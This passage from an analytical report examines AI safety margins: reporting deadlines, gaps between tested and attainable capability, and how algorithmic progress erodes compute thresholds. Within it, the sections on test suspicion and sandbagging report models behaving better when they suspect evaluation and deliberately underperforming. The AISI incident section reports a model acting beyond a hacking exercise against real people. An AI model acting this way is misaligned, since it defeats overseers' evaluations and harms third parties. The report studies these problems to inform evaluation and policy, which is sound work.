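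If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, the separate analysis of that model is due at release. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds just described, the analysis is due within 30 days of that conclusion.

These rules govern when Anthropic publishes, which may not be when it tests. If a report's coverage date is 30 days before publication and the next report comes six months later, readers could be relying on a description seven months out of date. In seven months, effective compute would grow about 3.6x at the slower rate and 13x at the faster one. The separate analyses narrow this gap, but the 30 days for an internal model start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when employees start using the model. The policy sets no deadline for that determination. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must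 explain any decision it made between reports to use such a model, and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcome the coverage of internal models and write that no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also point out that the system depends largely on Anthropic's own reporting, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

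The timing of OpenAI's tests during development and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds both depend on each company's forecast of how quickly its models will improve. As in the margin formula, faster progress or a longer wait before the next full assessment requires Google DeepMind to set a lower threshold.

### Warnings that come late

Anthropic's Risk Reports show that a developer can publish on schedule and still recognise a warning late. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey the report relied on. The review appeared in May, when the next report could already have been due.

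In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

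In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its separate assessment of research speed, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

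METR published its review on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after the date it was assessing. If the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 3.6 months, it would have roughly doubled during those weeks.

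## The gap between tested and attainable capability

Tests that understate what a model can do make a safety margin look larger than it is, however often they are run. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test measures and the capability a skilled user could get from the model. If a model scores 50 percent on a hacking test and a skilled user could get it to score 60, it is ten points closer to the danger threshold than the developer believes. The developer can't measure the gap and add it to the score, because measuring it requires the better method that the testers lacked.

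Much of the gap comes from how testers run the test. They may write a poor prompt, leave out a tool that an attacker would have, skip fine-tuning the model for the task, or allow too few attempts or too little computation per attempt. A model may also refuse a dangerous question that it could have answered, although someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Even a perfect test can become outdated if someone later invents a technique that makes the model more capable.

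Finding the best setup takes time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers had far less time than in the past to study models before release, and that the cost of computation was soaring.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on one test may represent a much larger improvement than ten points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues therefore converted improvements made after training into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement.

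To calculate the gain from a new technique, a researcher takes a model trained with compute C and measures its score on a particular task with and without the technique. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′ ÷ C. Effective compute uses a similar comparison, but developers usually calculate it from prediction error rather than a task score.

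Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running experiments, and these results often allowed only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training Toolformer about 1.5 × 10^22, so the gain was more than 20x. The fine-tuning added only about 0.1 percent to Toolformer's training compute. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain, even though one of its tools was a translator.

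| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on one set of language tests, about 2x on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9x on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
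| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26x on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Filtering a large number of candidate programs | About 6x on a coding test | About 0.45% | Under 2 times |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5x on at least one test, and some had a gain above 20x. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, so improving a leading model was affordable for many people who could never pay to train one.

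These figures probably overstate the gain on an average task. Researchers tend to publish techniques that work, and to demonstrate them where they work best. Comparing Toolformer with GPT-3 also mixes the effect of the tools with other differences between the two models. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the estimates were informative together. They found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models. But the measure leaves out some of the most important improvements. If a model cannot do a task at all without the technique, as with running chemistry experiments through a robot, there is no baseline score to compare against.

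### What these gains do to a 4x interval

A new technique equivalent to a 5x increase in effective compute would exceed Anthropic's former 4x testing interval without any further training. If effective compute also grew fourfold before the next test, the next model would be 20x ahead of the last one tested, at least on tasks where the technique worked. With a 20x technique, it would be 80x ahead.

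At the illustrative growth rate of 9x a year, a 5x gain equals almost nine months of ordinary progress, and a 20x gain equals more than sixteen. Anthropic's original 6x buffer could have absorbed a 5x gain, but only 1.2x would have remained, or about a month's growth. A 20x gain would have been more than three times the buffer.

This assumes that the testers missed the technique entirely. If they used methods worth 10x on a task and an attacker's methods were worth 20x, the gap would be only 2x. The margin for a fixed testing interval K then becomes

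margin ≥ K × g^(d + s) × E

where E is the elicitation gap, expressed as a compute-equivalent gain. With a 4x interval, growth of 9x a year and four months for testing and safeguards, the margin is about 8x when there is no gap. A 2x gap raises it to about 17x, and a 5x gap to about 42x.

Estimating E is hard because techniques don't combine predictably. In one case in the survey, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5x on science tests and more than 67x on mathematics tests. When researchers also had the model generate many answers and submit the most common one, the combined gains were more than 6x on science and more than 2,000x on mathematics.

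### Measurements on GPT-4 and its successors

METR (2024) measured how much post-training and better agent software improved a single base model, GPT-4. The 195 tasks included repairing servers, building a simple web service and answering difficult questions using a browser. In a basic agent program, the original pretrained model completed 5 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI's post-trained June 2023 version completed 30 percent.

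METR found that OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most advanced agent. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the post-training was equivalent to very roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on these tasks. A developer that tested only the pretrained model would have missed this entire gain.

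METR then tried to improve the agent itself by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and by training a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose from 30 to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. With the same model, two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a tester could easily widen the gap by choosing a weaker one.

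METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer had competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. A later result for software repair is consistent with this. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, Claude Opus 4 scored 67 percent on a standard coding test with only a command-line tool and 74 percent in a fuller setup.

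Coding is a poor guide to dangerous tasks, however, because developers already train their models heavily for it. METR warned that OpenAI might have done less to optimise GPT-4 for dangerous tasks, which could leave more room for easy improvements. METR also had no access to the model's weights and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games, shows how large the gap can be on unfamiliar tasks. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a human baseline, not just on how many games it completes. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets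 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent.

The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

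OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the benchmark's official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it used in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

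OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect when it tested the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
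| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a developer had set a trigger at 80 percent on this test, Astra would have stayed below it at every level of effort on the standard setup and passed it at every level on the adapted one. More effort would have helped on the standard setup but could not make up for the lost memory. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

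Adapting the setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, while moving to the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, raised the score on the standard setup by only 7.6 points. A developer that relied on standard scores to track progress between the two models would have measured only the smaller gain.

Customers can close the gap between tested and attainable capability without the developer's help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's open-source agent software helped Claude Opus 5 score 99.95 percent, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The exact difference is uncertain because the two scores may come from different sets of games and the company was promoting its own product.

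ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups because the standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A safety margin should use the higher score, because attackers will use whatever works. Even that score may understate what is attainable, since a model cannot score above 100 percent. The games are not dangerous tasks, though, and their fixed rules make them much simpler than real laboratories or computer networks, so the gap in biology or hacking may not be 30 points.

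### Thinking time and unused budgets

A tester also has to decide how much computation a model may use on each task. More thinking usually brings smaller and smaller improvements, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes. A tester might reasonably stop once the score levels off, though that point changes between generations of models. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's simulated company network at 100 million tokens, 200 times as many. Testing it with a token limit that was ample for GPT-4 would have missed much of its hacking ability.

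Raising the limit is not enough if the model stops before reaching it. *Agents are under-elicited*, a case study of optimisation tasks, gave agents a limited budget of data labels for improving their solutions. In one comparison, agents with ordinary prompts and software stopped after about 2,600 labels on average and scored 0.47. Agents with prompts and software designed to make them continue used about 9,800 and scored 0.85. They also used each label more effectively. Simple changes of this kind roughly doubled performance at every budget.

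This gap is much larger than the one METR found in 2024, but the two results don't conflict. METR was improving an agent on a broad mixture of tasks, while the later study focused on long optimisation problems, where persistence was especially useful. An attacker searching for a software flaw faces a similar problem and can also keep a model running for a long time.

### How policies allow for the gap

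The most direct way to allow for this gap is to remove refusals before testing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find prompts that defeated the safeguards, so they had to test versions of the model without any safety training that could hide its abilities. At a minimum, Anthropic would also fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as rarely as possible.

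A tester could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends checking which of the two explains a low score. It also advises testers to word questions in several ways, since a model may fail one version and answer another.

Removing safeguards can make a test dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. This makes the tests safer but removes a tool that real attackers have, so AISI needs a realistic substitute to avoid widening the gap between tested and attainable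 capability.

Under version 2.2, testers were to match the resources of a realistic attacker, including agent software, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The policy also allowed for techniques likely to appear soon. A model was safely below a threshold only if it was unlikely to reach it "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique was widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a large amount of custom infrastructure. This definition excluded methods that only a state or a rival AI company could develop.

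The policy's last allowance was its informal forecast of gains before the next full round. Anthropic described such forecasting as an open research problem. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up to the work by Davidson and colleagues, tried to make these forecasts more rigorous but acknowledged that it contained a lot of guesswork.

The policy set no number for any of these allowances, such as the points to add for an attacker's better prompts or the headroom to leave for a new technique. Its only figures were the 4x and six-month triggers for full testing. Six months of post-training adds about 1.7x at Anthropic's estimated rate. That is a plausible average, but a single new technique could add 5x or more on the tasks it suits. Google's early buffer of three months of fine-tuning progress was also measured in time rather than capability.

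A developer could estimate the allowance more precisely by retesting old models with today's best techniques. If a model was first tested a year ago, the rise in its score would show how much capability the original test missed or later techniques added. This would be only a guide to the next year, since an unusually good technique could arrive at any time.

### Models that suspect a test

Better prompts and larger budgets may not reveal what a model can do if it responds differently when it thinks it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks rules to finish a task. The figure does not show that the model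 was certain it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result.

Anthropic's own audits looked more closely at whether suspicion affected behaviour. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

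*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when a sentence added to the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and tested only one added sentence, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

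If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the results of alignment evaluations will be too reassuring, which is a serious problem. This matters less for capability evaluations, provided the model still tries its best. Testers need to know whether the model can write a working attack, and a model that asks permission first may still write one. The safety margin is affected only if suspicion makes the model try less hard or refuse more often, because its score would then be too low and the trigger would go off too late.

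AISI's July incident shows that models suspect they are being tested in capability evaluations too, though in this case the model went beyond the exercise instead of reducing its effort. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. This belief may not be why it went beyond the exercise, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

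Deliberate under-performance, often called sandbagging, would be harder to deal with. Repeated attempts will eventually reveal an ability that a model fails to show by chance, but if the model holds back consistently, the hundredth attempt may be no more informative than the first. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses reports of such behaviour on safety research. Those tasks don't test dangerous capability, but the reports give testers a reason not to assume full effort. Researchers are working on ways to detect sandbagging, and AISI published an evaluation of ten methods in December 2025.

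### Whether compute margins escape the problem

Training compute has no elicitation gap, because the number of operations used in training doesn't change if a prompt is poor or if a model underperforms when it detects a test. A developer could therefore use a compute trigger to require safeguards even when a model's test scores are misleadingly low.

But a count of training compute also misses gains made after training. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same training compute when it scored 70.3 percent as when it scored 100. Including fine-tuning in the count helps little when the fine-tuning uses as little compute as Toolformer's. Counting post-training captures more when a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, but it still leaves out the compute a model uses after release to think or to generate many answers.

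A regulator could allow for later gains by lowering the compute trigger. If models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP without any enhancements, a 20x allowance would put the trigger at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. But choosing that allowance would require testing models with and without the best available techniques. If the testers missed a technique, they could underestimate the gains and the trigger would be too high, just as a capability score from the same tests would be too low.

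## What algorithmic progress does to each kind of margin

Training methods keep improving, so each year a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. A safety margin measured in raw compute therefore shrinks even if nobody changes the number that defines it.

Suppose algorithmic progress makes each operation worth a times as much every year. After t years, a model trained with C operations performs as well as one that would originally have needed

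effective compute = C × a^t

If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, a compute limit that a regulator set three years ago now allows models with 27 times the effective compute it originally did. At 6x a year, it allows 216 times as much. If Anthropic had measured its original 6x buffer in raw operations, better algorithms alone would have used it up in about 20 months at the slower rate and in one year at the faster one.

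To keep the limit at the same level of capability, the regulator would have to divide it by a^t. That requires an estimate of a, and published estimates differ widely.

### Estimating the rate

Researchers could measure the rate of algorithmic progress by finding an old model and a new one that perform equally well, then dividing the old model's training compute by the new one's. Few pairs match that closely, so researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once.

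The best-known early estimate came from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which used hundreds of historical language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites its result as a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5x a year. It also cites Whitfill's objection that compute budgets and algorithms improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain about tenfold, leaving a rate of about 2x a year.

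In December 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate using the capability scale described earlier, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much a model gains from extra compute and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe. Since the recipe was constant within each family, any difference in capability had to come from compute. They then used the average k, 0.168, to calculate b for other models, and found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To gain 0.297 units from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), which is about 6.

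The answer depends heavily on k, which they could estimate from only three families of four models each.

| Model family | k | Estimated progress per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

A low k means extra compute explains little of the improvement over time, so the method attributes more of it to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the estimate would be 4x or 5x. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable models, they got about 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x.

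Some of the difference between 2.5x and 6x is probably because the two studies measured different things. The 2024 study was about pretraining, while the later one used the benchmark scores of finished models, so better post-training also raised b. Anthropic's informal estimates from May 2025 for better algorithms and post-training multiply to 8.4x a year, which is close to the upper figure from Ho and colleagues.

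| Rate per year | Basis | Drift of a fixed limit in three years | Time to drift tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2024 estimate after Whitfill's correction | 8x | 3.3 years |
| 2.5x | 2024 estimate | 16x | 2.5 years |
| 3x | Round figure for illustration | 27x | 2.1 years |
| 6x | 2025 estimate, most capable models | 216x | 1.3 years |
| 9x | 2025 estimate, best algorithms | 729x | 1 year |

### Gains that depend on scale

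The drift formula treats a new method as equally useful to every developer. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design they replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger amounts of compute used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

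Most other innovations made a small difference that stayed about the same across the sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced individual components and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most changes were worth less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, but the changes together were worth only 7.9x, so multiplying published gains can exaggerate progress. Even after adding innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than 100x of the 22,000x at small scale.

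They attribute most of the rest to the switch to Transformers and a correction to how developers divided their compute between more parameters and more data. Both changes help more as models grow. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 88 percent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct at 2023 budgets.

The measured rate could therefore overstate how fast a fixed limit drifts. Suppose a new design improves a model as much as 10x more compute would at 10^24 FLOP, and that this multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. As the leading developers move from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, their multiplier rises from 10x to 40x. A study that follows the leaders would record another fourfold gain in algorithms, although nobody had discovered anything new. A developer still working at 10^24 FLOP would get 10x throughout, so a limit at that level would drift by 10x and then stop.

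Gundlach and colleagues' experiments mainly cover changes in model design, and their curves extend far beyond the model sizes they trained. The experiments also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which became important after 2023. But they give a good reason not to apply a rate measured on leading models to a limit meant for much smaller ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they assumed a single rate because they lacked the data to test for a difference.

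### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how far a compute limit has drifted. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new capability records, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

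Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude and that some models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting it. Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. The disclosure therefore shows that a limit at 10^26 misses some very capable models, but it doesn't establish whether the limit misses the most capable ones.

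McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 limit for the rules not covering a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not apply to the hack and was narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. The compute limit may therefore be only part of the reason the hack was not covered.

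### When operations are not equal

A regulator who knew the exact rate of algorithmic progress could correct for it by lowering the compute limit on a schedule. That would be enough if developers still trained models in the same way, only more efficiently. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind argued that a schedule probably isn't enough, because the training process has changed. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. Developers now spend compute in several other ways, each of which affects capability differently.

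Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the clearest case. OpenAI's o1-high was probably GPT-4o with extra training of this kind, which likely added less than 10 percent to its training compute. It scored 77 percent on a test of difficult science questions, up from 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on hard mathematics problems, up from 50 percent. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

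Adding pretraining and reinforcement learning operations together can therefore give the same total for very different models. Suppose one operation of reinforcement learning is equivalent to ten of pretraining. A model with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining alone and a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning have the same total. But the second is equivalent to a model with 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, nearly three times as much as the first.

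A regulator could try to correct for this by weighting each kind of operation, but nobody knows what the weights should be. The return on reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the pretrained model and of the system that grades its answers, and may fall as developers do more reinforcement learning. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. At that pace, a weight based on the first reasoning models could soon have been wrong, and if returns fell far enough, it would have overstated what later models could do.

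Many developers also use a separate reward model to judge answers during reinforcement learning. Training and running it takes compute, and its quality affects what the main model learns. Epoch AI found that compute-based rules left this out.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can become much more capable than its own training compute would suggest, because it benefits from the compute that went into the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Meta later distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

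The formulas given earlier for counting operations show how much compute a rule can miss. Suppose a student with 50 billion parameters trains on one trillion tokens, and a teacher with one trillion parameters makes a prediction for each token. Training the student takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Prediction takes a third as many operations per parameter as training, but the teacher has 20 times as many parameters, so its predictions take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seven times the student's training compute. Training the teacher might have taken 10^26 FLOP.

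A rule that counts only the student's training would record 0.3 percent of the teacher's original compute. But counting all of the teacher's training would put every student above the limit, including very weak ones. A developer that trains on answers from a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used.

Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model, causes similar problems. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this material took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which is unusually high. A regulator can require developers to count those operations, as the EU does, but the count doesn't reflect the quality of the model that wrote the material. Models also filter and improve existing data, and for Kimi K2 they built practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It is hard to say which of these operations count as training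 the new model.

Distillation also complicates studies of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a student model's own training compute is a poor guide to how much compute it took to produce its capability. Their 6x figure therefore describes how quickly developers learned to train models without a teacher. Someone with access to a strong teacher may reach the same capability with less compute.

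### What effective compute absorbs

Effective compute corrects for many of these changes because developers calculate it from a model's performance. A distilled student that predicts text as well as a much larger model has about the same effective compute, regardless of how many operations its training used.

But effective compute corrects only for the algorithmic progress that its underlying measurement captures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, according to Radar Digital, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If Anthropic had calculated effective compute from loss, the three models would have had about the same effective compute, and a rule requiring a test at every 4x increase would not have applied to 3.6 or 3.7. The ten-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 equals about eight months of progress at the index's earlier rate.

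A developer could instead calculate effective compute from a capability index, but the conversion would depend on k. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, a gain of 0.3 units equals about a 6x increase in effective compute with their average k, 4.5x with the value for LLaMA 2 and 12x with the value for LLaMA 3.1. Under a 10x rule, that gain would require a test if the developer chose LLaMA 3.1 as its baseline, but not if it chose LLaMA 2.

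An old baseline can also make effective compute grow when there has been no algorithmic progress. If a new recipe has a scaling exponent of 0.06 and the baseline's is 0.05, using ten times as many operations multiplies effective compute by 10^(0.06 ÷ 0.05), or about 16. Gundlach and colleagues show that such differences in exponent exist, at least between LSTMs and Transformers, and describe measures of algorithmic efficiency as "strongly reference-dependent". Switching to a newer baseline would remove the distortion but change the meaning of every limit already set.

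### What happens to a capability margin

A margin in test scores does not drift in this way, and the developer doesn't need to know *a* to apply it. If the trigger is 60 percent on a hacking test, a model that scores 65 percent has crossed it, whether the improvement came from more compute, reinforcement learning or a stronger teacher model.

A developer that sets its margin by measured capability still needs to know the rate of algorithmic progress if it wants a warning before training. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress alone adds about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with the same compute budget as last year's model, which was 0.3 units below the trigger. The central estimate puts the new model at the trigger, but the range runs from 0.2 units below it to 0.2 above, so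 the budget is a poor guide to whether the model will cross it.

Faster progress also shortens the time a capability margin lasts. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best scores rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. A margin of 0.55 units would have lasted 19 months at the first rate and less than 10 at the second. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 percent acceleration on its own index in April 2024, which is almost identical.

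Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, if the scores contained a realistic amount of noise. By then, a developer with a margin of ten months would have used up between a fifth and a third of it. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. A developer could use the method to decide when to look more closely, but would need other evidence before changing its margin.

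New methods can also make a model more capable after it has been tested. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems when its reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone later discovers such a method, anyone with enough compute can apply it to them. The margin then no longer holds, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A company that keeps its weights private can at least test the model again before it uses the new method.

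### Leaders and followers

Algorithmic progress affects who can build a dangerous model in two ways. It lets a leading developer get more capability from the same compute, and it lets a developer further behind reach the leader's current capability later, at a lower cost. A fixed compute limit works very differently in these two cases.

If leading developers spend the most compute, the first model with a dangerous capability will probably be above the limit. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to continue to appear first among the models with the most compute. The limit then does its job, and the leader has to test the model and install safeguards. Later models with the same capability need less and less compute, until one is below the limit. If the first model used C₁ operations and the limit is C₀, this takes

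years until a follower can stay below the limit = ln(C₁ ÷ C₀) ÷ ln a

With a limit at 10^25 FLOP and a first model at 10^26, algorithmic progress takes about 25 months to bring the same capability under the limit when efficiency improves 3x a year, and 15 months at 6x. A more efficient first model leaves less time. If it needed only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same process takes about eight months at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one. During these months, software companies can fix the flaws that the first model finds, and governments can prepare for many others to have the same capability.

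backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that governments could watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than its designers thought, smaller clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier to run, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

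Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the compute needed to about a third. A developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match that model, and more to match Fable 5.2. These are guesses about secret figures, but they illustrate how a leading model can remain out of some developers' reach even after a large gain in efficiency.

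How quickly followers catch up also depends on their scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest improvements have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little, and capability will spread more slowly than the 6x rate implies. Distillation speeds the spread, since it lets a small developer benefit from a leader's compute without paying for it. The rate for leading models is therefore an uncertain guide to how quickly others will follow.

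### Lowering or raising the limit

Lawmakers can revise a compute limit, and Anthropic now recommends that they do. It called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said the lower figure would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also wants rules to account for a model's capability and how much AI is speeding up research.

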